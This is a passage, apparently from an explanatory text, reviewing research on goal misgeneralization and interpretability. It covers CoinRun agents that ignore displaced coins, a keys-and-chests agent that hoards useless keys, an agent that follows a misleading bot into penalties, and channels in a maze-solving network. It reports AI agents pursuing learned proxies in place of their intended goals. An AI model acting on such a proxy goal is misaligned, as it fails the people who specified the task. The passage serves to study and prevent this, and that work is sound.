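The two interventions also differ in size. Ablation moves the activation to the average of the two languages. Steering at strength 1 moves it the full distance from one language to the other, and the 99.4% result came from steering at strength 5. On Ahmad and colleagues' dose scale, ablation is 0, strength 1 is −1 and strength 5 is −9, so the 99.4% result is limited evidence of how the model normally works. A result for steering from Spanish to Chinese is more convincing, because strength 1 at layer 20 changed the language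 completely with little repetition.

The medical mistakes and the direction of cause showed the reverse pattern. Erasing the concept's direction mattered, but pushing along it did not help. The steering test alone would not have shown that the models were using those directions. Walsh and Barkett did not try erasing their direction, so their result doesn't show that Gemma ignores whether an account is open.

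### When steering fails

An attempt to steer a model may fail because it used the wrong direction. Liu found that probe weights and differences between averages sorted mistakes into three kinds about equally well, with 51.2% and 51.5% accuracy, although they pointed in quite different directions. Being able to read a concept therefore doesn't determine which direction to steer in. The direction that detects something in the prompt may also differ from the one that produces the response to it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) treats these as separate directions, comparing one that detects made-up names with another that makes a model refuse to answer.

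Walsh and Barkett tested a single layer, which may also have been the wrong one. In Qwen 3.5-2B, steering from English to Spanish worked best around layers 5 to 7 and 17 to 21. Steering from English to Chinese worked best from layer 17 onwards and was noticeably weaker around layer 12. Someone who tried only layer 12 might have concluded that the language direction had little influence.

The strength of steering needs the same care, because steering that is too strong or too weak is uninformative. With moderate steering into Chinese, Qwen answered 80.5% of a set of school science questions correctly, compared with 92.0% without steering. With strong steering, it wrote Chinese every time and never gave a valid answer. Researchers should try several strengths in both directions and compare them with the natural difference between paired prompts.

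If a model encodes the concept non-linearly, there may be no fixed push that works for every activation. In the earlier example, plural nouns have the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and singular nouns have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Adding (0, −2) turns the first plural into a singular, but it also turns the second singular into a plural. This problem can occur even when a linear probe succeeds, because a model may carry a linear trace of a concept while relying on a non-linear version of it. Liu trained a small network to choose a different change for each activation, which raised medical accuracy by 2.8 points. After so many attempts, this modest gain could be due to chance.

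Some of these explanations are easy to test. Before steering, researchers can change the concept in the prompt and see whether the behaviour changes. The gambling results pool 25 models, so they don't establish how much the wording affects Gemma's own wagers. If the wording doesn't affect them, steering has no effect to reproduce. The same edited prompts can also test the probe. In work on robot models, *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) requires a probe to follow such a change without retraining, which guards against probes that have learned a shortcut.

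Random directions are a useful control even when steering fails. In Walsh and Barkett's experiments, wagers rose by about 7 to 15 francs whichever way they steered, and random steering of the same strength would show whether any disturbance of that size raises wagers. Ablation experiments should include random directions too, as Liu's did. Researchers also need a direction known to change behaviour in the same set-up, such as Liu's refusal direction, and enough test items to rule out an effect large enough to matter.

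Patching in the whole activation from the paired prompt, at the same layer and position, would probably be the most informative addition. For Gemma, this means copying the last position's activation from the realized version of a story into the paper version. If this changed the wager the way changing the wording does, but adding v did not, v would be the wrong direction or only part of the right one. If patching the whole activation made no difference, the researchers would need to try other layers and positions before concluding that Gemma does not use information about whether the account is open.

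## CoinRun: an agent that ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin

It is hard to change one thing in a prompt and hold the rest fixed. This is easier in a video game, where researchers can move an object and watch where the agent goes. In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels at random, so memorising a few routes does not help. But in the ordinary game, the coin is always at the far right, next to a wall.

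In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 levels of this kind. Touching the coin ended the level and earned a reward of 10, the only reward available. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin could be anywhere within reach. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

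The reward was correct throughout training, but "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward could not favour one over the other.

### Coins collected by accident

An agent that crosses the whole level will touch some coins without aiming for them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with displaced coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, but a program that switched randomly between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, which could easily account for the other 3.63 points. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

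In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made a cleaner comparison. They trained their own CoinRun agents ten times, with different random starting points, and tested the same agents with visible coins and with invisible coins that still gave the reward. The agents earned nearly the same reward in both cases, so they must have been hitting the coins by accident.

Langosco and colleagues also calculated how often a policy that could not see the coin would miss it. Their agent missed the coin less often than that, even when the coin was at the end of every training level. It may therefore have responded to coins a little, although it usually ran past them.

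### Moving the coin in a few training levels

Langosco and colleagues next trained agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Randomizing its position in just 2% of levels made the failure much rarer, and larger shares reduced it further. One reader of an earlier version of the work estimated that the 2% share cut the failure rate by about two thirds. The same reader noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share rose, possibly because of the extra variety.

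Shah and colleagues trained agents that collected coins anywhere in the level, even though the coin had been placed at random within only the rightmost 20% of each training level.

A few exceptions will not always be enough, because an agent that ignores them loses so little. Suppose 2% of the training levels have a displaced coin, and an agent that ignores coins collects 55% of those by accident and all of the others. Its average score is

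0.98 × 100% + 0.02 × 55% = 99.1%

If training stops within one point of the best possible score, it could produce either this agent or one that goes for the coin. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that if the share of levels that separate the two goals is no larger than the shortfall from the best score that training tolerates, some agent that pursues the proxy everywhere can still pass. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such an agent. In CoinRun, training mostly avoided it when 2% of the levels separated the two goals.

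Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by *regret*, the best possible reward on a level minus the reward the agent earns there. The coin-ignoring agent has an average regret of 0.9 points, but its regret is 100 points on any level where it misses the coin. A second procedure that keeps searching for high-regret levels would soon train the agent almost entirely on levels where it misses the coin. The researchers proved that if an agent's worst-case regret is within some margin of the lowest achievable, its average reward is within the same margin of the best on every mixture of the available levels. In their tests on small grid-based games, existing methods of this type resisted goal misgeneralization better than training on a fixed mixture, but did not always prevent it. The approach also assumes that researchers can generate levels with displaced coins and that the reward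 is still correct in those levels.

Armstrong and colleagues tried a method that used no rewards from the new levels. Their proprietary algorithm, ACE, used observations from 50 levels with displaced coins to produce two rules that both fitted the original rewards. One amounted to going right and the other to getting the coin. A person could then choose between them by looking at two pictures.

| Agent | Displaced coins collected |
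|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both rules | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the coin | 71.70% |

The last agent also turned back for the coin in the level where the ordinary agent had kept jumping against the wall. This is better evidence that its goal changed than the percentages are, because those could also rise if the agent only got better at surviving.

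It is still hard to predict which goal an agent will learn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this problem using agents from over 100 training pipelines, each tested in more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

### A coin feature inside the network

These agents have two outputs. The *policy* assigns a probability to each action, and the agent draws its next move from those probabilities. The *value estimate* predicts how much reward is still to come. In 2020, a team led by Jacob Hilton studied the internals of such a network that they had trained on CoinRun with the coin in its usual place.

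They used *attribution*, which divides an output among the activations of an earlier layer. It multiplies each activation by an averaged slope, much as Marks and colleagues later did for features. The attributions add up to the difference between the value estimate and what it would be if all the layer's activations were zero.

The team grouped the activations into a few features and labelled each by the parts of the screen that activated it most. One feature responded to coins, and its attribution to the value estimate was usually positive. In one scene, the network apparently mistook a curved yellow-brown shape beside a wall for a coin, and the estimate rose from 95% to 98% for one step.

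Attribution to the value estimate is only weak evidence that the agent was trying to get the coin, because the policy makes the moves. The team edited the network to test the features for buzzsaws and for enemies moving left, but did not test the coin this way. Removing the direction for buzzsaws raised the share of levels lost to buzzsaws from 0.37% to 12.76% and left the other failure rates almost unchanged, which is good evidence that the policy used the buzzsaw feature.

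Hilton's team also warned that attributions could mislead when two things always appear together, as coins and long walls do at the end of every level. If the value estimate should rise by 2 points there, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same total, just as different weights on phones and hands fitted the same training pictures.

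### The same tools on displaced coins

In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021), jbkjr and Langosco put the network that Hilton's team had published into levels where the coin had been moved. The network ran to the end and ignored the coin unless it happened to bump into it. Although it had a coin feature, it behaved just like jbkjr and Langosco's own agents.

They then applied the 2020 tools to the new levels, where the coin generally no longer had a positive attribution. When they looked for features again, they found several that responded to coins together with buzzsaws or coloured ground, but none that seemed to detect coins regardless of the surroundings. They called these results somewhat inconclusive, because the network was clearly sensitive to coins in some way.

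Hilton agreed in a comment on the post that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level. But he pointed out several problems with the comparison:

- The network came from the original version of CoinRun, while the new levels came from a later version without the grey squares in the top left corner. These squares show the agent's speed, so the test changed more than the position of the coin.
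- jbkjr and Langosco had used the new levels both to choose the features and to calculate the attributions. The old coin feature might still have had some positive attribution, but too little for the method to select it. Hilton suggested choosing the features on ordinary levels and calculating the attributions on the new ones.
- The coin's attribution could have fallen because the feature was less active or because later layers responded to it less. Hilton thought both were probably involved.
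- The examples that activate a feature most can all show coins even if coins contribute only slightly to it, as with the hands around phones.

The third point matters most for deciding what the network had encoded. If the feature was less active when the coin was away from the wall, it was partly detecting the coin's usual surroundings. If it was just as active but had less influence, the network still recognised the coin, and the change came later in the computation. The published attributions can't distinguish these cases, but a simple test could have: recording the feature's activation on screens that differed only in the coin's position.

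The fact that the agent ignored the coins is stronger evidence about its policy than any of the attributions. The 2020 attributions may still be correct for the levels on which the team calculated them, because the coin may well have raised the value estimate there.

### Testing the value estimate and the policy separately

In their 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues compared their own agent's average value estimate over 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. This counts against the idea that the value estimate generally rises when a coin is in view, though an average could hide opposite effects on different images.

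The value estimate could therefore have depended on the end wall while the policy followed a different cue. In ordinary levels, an agent that goes right behaves the same as one that looks for a tall wall, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to tell them apart. An agent seeking the wall should have stopped there or come back after passing through it.

The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through each time. In a typical run, the value estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin used to be, and fell once the agent had passed it. If the policy had been choosing moves to keep the value estimate high, the agent would have stayed in front of the wall. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the value estimate and the policy had learned different proxies for the coin.

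The two outputs share the network's early layers, but each has later layers of its own, and they learn to predict different things. Take two moments in a training level with a clear path ahead, one 200 steps from the coin and one 10 steps from it. Under Langosco and colleagues' settings, a reward is worth 0.1% less for every step of delay, so the correct value estimates are

0.999²⁰⁰ = 82% and 0.999¹⁰ = 99%

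of the full reward. The value estimate needs some sign of how close the end is, and a wall is a good one. The best action is the same at both moments, which is to run right. The policy has to notice enemies and gaps, but in training it never needed to know whether the wall was near.

The value estimate influences the policy during training, when actions become more likely if they turn out better than the estimate predicted. But as jbkjr and Langosco point out, the agent does not use the estimate when choosing a move. For training, the estimate only has to be accurate, whichever cue it is based on. Even if the estimate correctly depended on the coin, the policy might still not go after the coin.

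The permeable wall test is limited because training levels ended at the coin beside the wall, so the agent had no experience of what lay beyond it. "Keep going right" describes well how the policy extended what it had learned, but the test doesn't show that the network represents going right as an aim.

### When behaviour counts as pursuing a goal

Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization avoids this question by comparing two explanations of the agent's path, τ. One explanation is that the agent is pursuing some goal R. The other is that it is a *device*, which follows a fixed rule d from what it sees to what it does:

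p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × P(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × P(d)

P(R) and P(d) are the probabilities assigned to each goal and each rule before anyone has seen the path. The sums run over all the goals and all the rules under consideration. An agent shows goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agent is on average larger than p_device. The first condition means that the agent failed at the intended task, and the second means that it behaved as if it had a goal.

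They checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths they had made to imitate each type of behaviour. The table gives negative logarithms, so a smaller number means a better explanation.

| Path | As a goal | As a device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its old place, path reaches it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 99.99% |
| Goal moved, path goes to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 99.99% |
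| Start moved, path is mostly random | 72 | 69 | 6.74% |
| Goal moved, path reaches it | 10.5 | 30.5 | 99.99% |

The second row is goal misgeneralization. In the third row, the ability to navigate has failed as well, and the definition correctly excludes it.

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a practical way to calculate these sums for something as complicated as CoinRun, and that it is hard to decide beforehand how plausible each goal is. The choice of rules may matter as much. In the grid, a device could respond only to the kind of square directly in front of it. A broader set of rules might include "run right and jump when something is in the way", which would explain much of what the CoinRun agent does without assuming a goal.

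Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization more broadly, so that it also covers networks trained without rewards. The network's behaviour in the new setting must fit some other goal and not the intended one, and the network must still be *capable* of the intended task. They provisionally count it as capable if a little more training would let it do the task well. They don't require the network to represent a goal internally.

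Armstrong and colleagues' results are some evidence that the CoinRun agent meets the last condition. After a person had chosen the coin rule, ACE needed only 100,000 further steps of training, compared with 200 million originally. The agent probably already had most of the skills needed to fetch coins, although it collected 71.70% of them, which leaves some doubt about how well it had learned the task.

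Another test is to put the supposed goal within immediate reach and see what the agent does. *The Reasons that Agents Act* describes researchers placing the coin directly in front of a CoinRun agent.

The agent trained in the ordinary way still ran to the end of the level. Under the definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for running there. An agent trained with coins in varied places no longer heads for the end once the coin is in front of it, so it does count as having intended to get the coin.

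### Collecting keys that open nothing

In CoinRun, reaching the end of the level doesn't itself earn the agent a reward. A proxy can also be something the agent needs, but only in a limited amount. Langosco and colleagues built a maze with keys and chests, where the agent earned rewards only for opening chests and used up one key on each.

The number of chests an agent can open is

chests opened = min(keys collected, chests available)

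Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open another chest and collecting keys was always useful. Test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so some keys were not needed. In a maze with 6 keys and 3 chests, for example, any key after the third had no chest to open.

The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It sometimes got stuck trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the ones it had already collected. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest this goal was easier to learn because an agent comes across keys more often than it earns rewards.

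A commenter on the 2021 post proposed another description, "collect all the keys and then open all the chests". An agent that did this would eventually earn every reward, but later than necessary. The two descriptions differ in what the agent does once it has all the keys. When the actual agent chased the displayed keys instead of opening the remaining chests, its behavior fit the earlier description better, but it did this only occasionally.

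### Following a partner in the wrong order

Langosco and colleagues designed their environments to produce the failure, but Shah and colleagues describe a case that arose without anyone planning it. An agent had to visit five coloured spheres in a simulated 3D world full of obstacles, in an order that changed every time. It got a reward for visiting the right sphere next and a penalty for visiting a wrong one.

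During training, a programmed bot sometimes accompanied the agent, visited the spheres in the correct order and disappeared at a random moment. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after it had gone. It received no reward specifically for following, but it was trained in part to predict where the bot was.

Shah and colleagues then replaced this bot with one that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it anyway and collected repeated penalties. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, because it was still good at getting around the obstacles and keeping up with the bot. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. This is a failure of capability, which usually does much less harm.

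The agent also received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information it needed to notice that something was wrong. The intended behaviour was to follow the bot to the first couple of spheres, register the penalty and start exploring. But no partner in training had misled the agent, so it had never needed to use a penalty to decide whether to keep following. Shah and colleagues did not check whether the penalties were readable from the agent's activations. The agent may have encoded them without using them for this decision, or discarded them earlier in the network.

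The agent's developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners, so that following would sometimes be a mistake. Like moving the coin, this remedy depends on someone anticipating the problem, in this case an unreliable partner.

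## The maze agent: the cheese or the corner where cheese used to be

In a second game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent, a mouse, to find a piece of cheese in a maze. Reaching the cheese ended the level and earned a reward of 10. The mazes measured up to 25 by 25 squares and had no loops, so only one route connected any two squares. The agent saw the whole maze at every step.

When the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, the agent learned to go to that corner and ignored cheese anywhere else. Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the cheese placed randomly within a square region in that corner, using a larger region for each new agent. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

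When the region is one square, the cheese is always in the corner, just as the coin is always at the end of the level in CoinRun. When the region is 5 by 5 squares, an agent that goes to the corner and stops will usually miss the cheese, so a successful agent must have learned something about cheese. But the training mazes still don't determine how it should treat cheese far from the corner, because an agent can find the cheese every time in training either by heading for the region and then looking for cheese or by looking for cheese from the start.

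### The choice at the fork

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the agent with the 5-by-5 region. They ran it in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the region and the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a fork.

The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. It went to the corner in many of the others, and to neither place in some. Few of the successes could have been accidents like the ones in CoinRun, because an agent heading for the corner would not pass the cheese.

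To find out what the choice depended on, Mini and colleagues fitted a model that predicts the probability of reaching the cheese from three distances:

P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃

Here d₁ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, d₂ is the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and d₃ is the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The fitted b₁, b₂ and b₃ were all negative, so greater distances made the agent less likely to go for the cheese. The table gives the accuracy on mazes not used for fitting.

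| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three distances | 82.4% |
| All except cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| All except steps from fork to cheese | 81.9% |
| All except straight line from fork to cheese | 81.7% |

The three distances removed nearly two fifths of the errors, and the distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. An agent that cared only about cheese would have no reason to respond to that distance once its own distance from the cheese was fixed. An earlier blog post by Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), also titled *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, describes two example mazes. In one, the agent made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, and in the other it passed up cheese that was only two squares off its route but further from the corner.

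The agent therefore used both cues, and the cheese had more influence when it was close to where it had been in training. The same was true of agents trained with other regions. Mini and colleagues fitted the model to 13 agents, whose training regions ranged from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15 squares, and b₁ was negative for all of them. The two agents with the smallest regions never pursued cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 squares.

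The evidence that straight-line distance from the fork matters is weaker. Mini and colleagues think cheese attracts the agent more when it looks close, even if the route to it is long. This would be odd for an agent that had learned only to reach the reward quickly, since walls make the straight line irrelevant. But straight-line distance and the number of steps from fork to cheese are strongly correlated, so their effects are hard to separate, and b₃ was zero or positive for 4 of the 13 agents. There is better evidence that the number of steps matters. In a pair of mazes with the same straight-line distances, the agent was far less likely to pursue the cheese when the route to it was longer.

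### Channels that track the cheese

The network processes the picture of the maze as a stack of grids called *channels*. About halfway through the network, there are 128 channels, each with 16 by 16 activations, for a total of 32,768. Each position in a grid corresponds roughly to a place in the maze. When Mini and colleagues moved the cheese, the positive activations in 11 of these channels moved with it, so those channels encode where the cheese is.

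Mini and colleagues tested whether the agent uses the 11 channels by replacing their activations with those from a different maze, a method known as activation patching, which they call *resampling*. If the channels affect behaviour only by encoding where the cheese is, the replacement should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and when the cheese is elsewhere in the other maze, the agent should behave as if its own cheese had moved there.

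They did this in 200 mazes and checked the agent's most likely action at the fork. That action changed in 40% of the mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

The 11% shows that the channels carry something besides the location of the cheese, such as the layout of the walls, and that this affects the agent's choice. It serves as a baseline, as the paraphrases did for the edited medical questions. The 40% includes this effect as well as that of a new cheese location, so the 29-point difference is better evidence that the agent uses the location than the 40% alone.

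The agent may have used the channels in many of the remaining 60% of mazes too. A new cheese location can lead to the same move as before, especially if the agent was already heading for the corner. Other channels may still encode the cheese's original location.

As a control, Mini and colleagues did the same with 11 randomly chosen channels. This time they measured the average change in the agent's action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes.

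| Channels replaced | Other maze has cheese in the same place | Other maze has cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Moving the cheese in the other maze increased the effect only for the cheese-tracking channels. Mini and colleagues admit that the increase is smaller than they would expect if these channels carried only the cheese's location. However, the average includes every corridor where the agent has only one sensible move, so it can hide large changes at a few forks.

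### Changing the target with one activation

Mini and colleagues could also redirect the agent without a second maze. They chose a place in the maze, set the matching activation in channel 55, one of the 11 channels, to 5.5, and left the other 32,767 activations unchanged. The agent often went towards the chosen place and ignored the real cheese.

Channel 55 is normally about 0.6 at the cheese and −0.2 elsewhere, but this edit uses 5.5. On Ahmad and colleagues' dose scale, a dose of −1 would imitate real cheese at the new place, and 5.5 is a dose of about −13. The edit shows that later layers respond to the channel, but because it is so large, it is weak evidence of how much they rely on the channel at its normal strength. Resampling is better evidence of that because the replacement activations come from real mazes.

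To measure how well the edits worked, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and calculated a score for the route from the start to each square:

route score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

Here t is the number of steps and each p is the probability that the agent makes the right move at that step. Taking the root lets us compare long and short routes fairly, but it also makes the scores look high. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the score is 0.62, although the agent follows the whole route only 24% of the time.

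In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, Mini and colleagues got an average score of 0.647 by editing channel 55 and 0.695 by editing all 11 channels, using a smaller value of 1.0 in each. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. They conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits they didn't find. Part of the gap could also arise because the edit was crude, changing only one position in each channel. But an ablation by Turner and colleagues also suggests that there are other circuits, since setting channel 55 to zero reduced cheese-seeking reliably but only slightly.

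The edits worked less well on squares far from the route to the top-right corner. One author guessed that, in the largest mazes, they could send the agent to the top left about 50% of the time and to the bottom right about 14%. Resampling had the same limit. When the activations came from a maze with cheese near the corner, the agent went to where that cheese had been, but it usually ignored locations far from the corner, as it often ignores real cheese there.

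### Subtracting the cheese

Mini and colleagues also tried steering with a *cheese vector*, the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the same maze:

v = h(with cheese) − h(without cheese)

They calculated v once, with the agent at its starting square, and subtracted it from the activations at every step. At the starting square, this gives the activations for a maze without cheese. Elsewhere the result is less predictable, because the activations also depend on the agent's position.

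In 100 mazes, subtracting v lowered the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the fork from 81% to 3%. Adding random numbers of similar size made the agent's movements incoherent, so the effect of subtracting v was not just general damage.

Adding v had almost no effect on the agent's choices. If v represented how much the agent wanted cheese, adding it should have made the agent pursue cheese more often. Mini and colleagues think that subtracting v hides the cheese from the rest of the network rather than making the agent want it less. An agent that can already see the cheese would then gain little from a stronger signal that it is there.

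Two further results support this. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. In some mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect on behaviour as removing the cheese from the picture. In a few others it did not, so "hiding the cheese" only approximately describes what the subtraction does.

They made a similar vector for the corner by comparing each maze with a version in which the agent could get further into the top right. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there. Each vector therefore worked in only one direction, and a researcher who tried only the other direction would have found no effect.

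### A belief about the cheese or a desire for it

Turner and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese. A reader of their post objected that it might only encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. When the cheese moves, the agent's belief should change rather than its desire, so a channel that tracks the cheese's position is at least as likely to encode a belief as a desire.

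One of the authors replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" meant the part of the network that draws the agent towards a place that tracks the cheese. By this definition, changing the agent's estimate of the cheese's location also changes the motivation. The author argued that any motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations, none of which will look like a motivation by itself. The authors also thought that different channels, such as 42 and 88, trigger cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions, so the channels are not just copies of the same map.

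The reader accepted that motivations must be made of simpler parts but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a more capable agent. If an agent makes complicated plans, it is hard to work out which false belief would make it do a particular thing. The author agreed that this kind of editing was probably impractical for very capable systems and said the main aim was to understand how motivations are built.

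The experiments fit the reader's description better. Subtracting the cheese vector resembles hiding the cheese, and adding it does not strengthen the pursuit. When resampling places the cheese far from the corner, the agent often ignores it, as it does real cheese there. So the channels seem to supply the location, while other parts of the network determine how strongly cheese there attracts the agent compared with the corner. The retargeting results are less clear because an unnaturally large activation in channel 55 attracted the agent more strongly than a normal one, so the pursuit depends on the activation's size as well as its position.

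Editing the location can send the agent to a chosen square, but it doesn't make the agent generally prefer cheese to the corner.

Some channels in other agents encode plans instead of locations. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network trained to play Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto targets. In some of its channels, a high activation at a square means that the agent will later push a box on that square in a particular direction. Moving the activation there would change the agent's plan for a box without moving the box.

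### A signal to go up

The maze network also has channels that relate more to the decision than to the location of the cheese. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023) examines channel 121 in the last convolutional layer, shortly before the network chooses a move. In mazes with cheese in the training region, a high total activation in this channel almost always meant that the route to the cheese went up.

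The table covers 1,000 mazes of each kind in which the agent was at a fork and the channel's total was above 30.

| | Cheese in the training region | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Route to the cheese goes up | 99.5% | 39.1% |
| Agent most likely to go up | 99.7% | 95.1% |

A researcher who looked only at training mazes would probably have labelled this channel "the cheese is up". That label would have predicted both the position of the cheese and the agent's move almost perfectly. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went up, but usually towards the corner, so "go up" is a better label. The forks in the first group were on average closer to both the cheese and the corner, so some of the contrast may come from the choice of mazes.

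An ablation tested whether channel 121 causes the agent to move up. With the cheese in the bottom-right corner, setting the channel to zero raised how often the agent reached it from 40% to 52% in 1,000 mazes. The agent starts in the bottom left and seldom needs to go up to reach that cheese, so weakening any signal to go up might help. The result is good evidence that the channel pushes the agent up, but it doesn't show that the preference for the corner originates in the channel. Earlier layers must activate the channel as the agent heads to the corner, and the experiment did not explain why.

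### Training on the mazes where the agent does worst

Editing one channel fixes the behaviour only in some mazes, so training the agent to go for the cheese from the start would be better. As with the displaced coins, including a few training mazes with the cheese elsewhere may not be enough. If the cheese is away from the corner in one training maze in a thousand, an agent that always goes to the corner loses only 0.1% of the reward on average, but its regret in that maze is 100%.

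The *minimax regret* training that Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose makes the agent's largest regret as small as possible. Their two theorems scale rewards from 0 to 1 and use these quantities:

- ε is how far below the best possible score training allows the agent to fall.
- α is the share of training levels in which pursuing the proxy can cost the agent more than C.
- β is the share of such levels after training, when people put the agent to use.

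If α ≤ ε, an agent that pursues the proxy can pass ordinary training and then lose more than β × C on average in use. For example, if α is 0.001, ε is 0.01, β is 0.9 and C is 0.8, an agent could come within 0.01 of the best score in training but fall short by more than 0.72 in use.

The proof uses an agent that always pursues the proxy. This agent loses nothing in levels where the proxy and the goal agree, and at most 1 in the others. Its average loss is therefore at most α, which is within the tolerance allowed in training.

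An agent that sees the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest achievable regret is zero. By the theorem about minimax regret, an agent whose largest regret is within 0.01 of that would lose at most 0.01 in any level, and so at most 0.01 on average over any mixture of levels it meets in use. If the agent sees only part of each level, even the best agent may have some regret, so the guarantee is weaker.

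### How well it worked

The guarantee depends on finding the levels with the highest regret, which real training methods can only do approximately. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three small games. They varied the share of levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy, going from 10% down to one in 100,000. In the first game, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. In the second, it usually lies on a dish, and the agent may learn to look for the dish. The third is a version of the game with keys and chests.

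The experiments compared ordinary training, which draws levels in fixed proportions, with two methods based on regret. One, *prioritized level replay*, stores levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and trains on those. The other, *ACCEL*, also creates new levels by making small changes to the stored ones. In the main experiments, these changes never turned an ordinary level into one that separated the goal from the proxy.

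In the corner game and the game with keys, ordinary training led to goal misgeneralization until about 10% of the levels separated the two goals. In the dish game, about 1% was enough to prevent it, so the threshold depends on the game. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels had already made the failure much rarer.

The regret-based methods usually trained on the separating levels far more often than those levels occurred. In the corner game, all of these methods produced agents that pursued the cheese when only 1% of the levels separated the goals, and some did at even lower percentages. The shift from pursuing the corner to pursuing the cheese was often gradual. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese around a single maze, agents trained with more advanced methods, or on more separating levels, found it in more places.

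The methods did worse when they estimated regret badly. A training method usually doesn't know the best possible reward in a level, so the more practical version used the highest reward the agent had earned there. Suppose an agent has always gone to the corner of a maze and never found the cheese. Its best reward and its latest reward are both 0, so its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is close to 1. The method would then drop the maze the agent most needs to practise on.

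This was a particular problem in the game with keys and chests, where an agent rarely earns a high reward by chance in the levels where the intended goal and the proxy differ. ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than ordinary training in that game. When a program calculated the best possible reward exactly, ACCEL produced agents that pursued the intended goal in all three games, even when the two goals differed in only one level in 100,000. Such a program is easy to write for a small maze but would be much harder for most real tasks.

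Replay also can't select a level that never occurs. For the mouse with the 5-by-5 region, replaying the hardest training mazes would never have put cheese in the bottom left. In the corner game, ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralization even when none of the starting levels had cheese outside the corner, but only when its changes to the levels could move the cheese out of the corner.

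## Colour or shape: which feature of a goal object an agent pursues

Moving the cheese could separate it from the corner where it usually lay, but the features of a single object are harder to separate because they move together. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, placed at random in each maze. They then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to get there.

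During training, "go to yellow things" and "go to lines" earned the same reward. Choosing the gem is goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted lines.

### What the agent could see

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) first reports a flaw in the original test. The network receives a picture of the maze shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. In a sample of 100 mazes, the shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. The objects that remained covered one to four pixels. If the agent always took the gem when it couldn't see the line, then taking the gem 89% of the time overall would mean taking it about 78% of the time when the line was visible.

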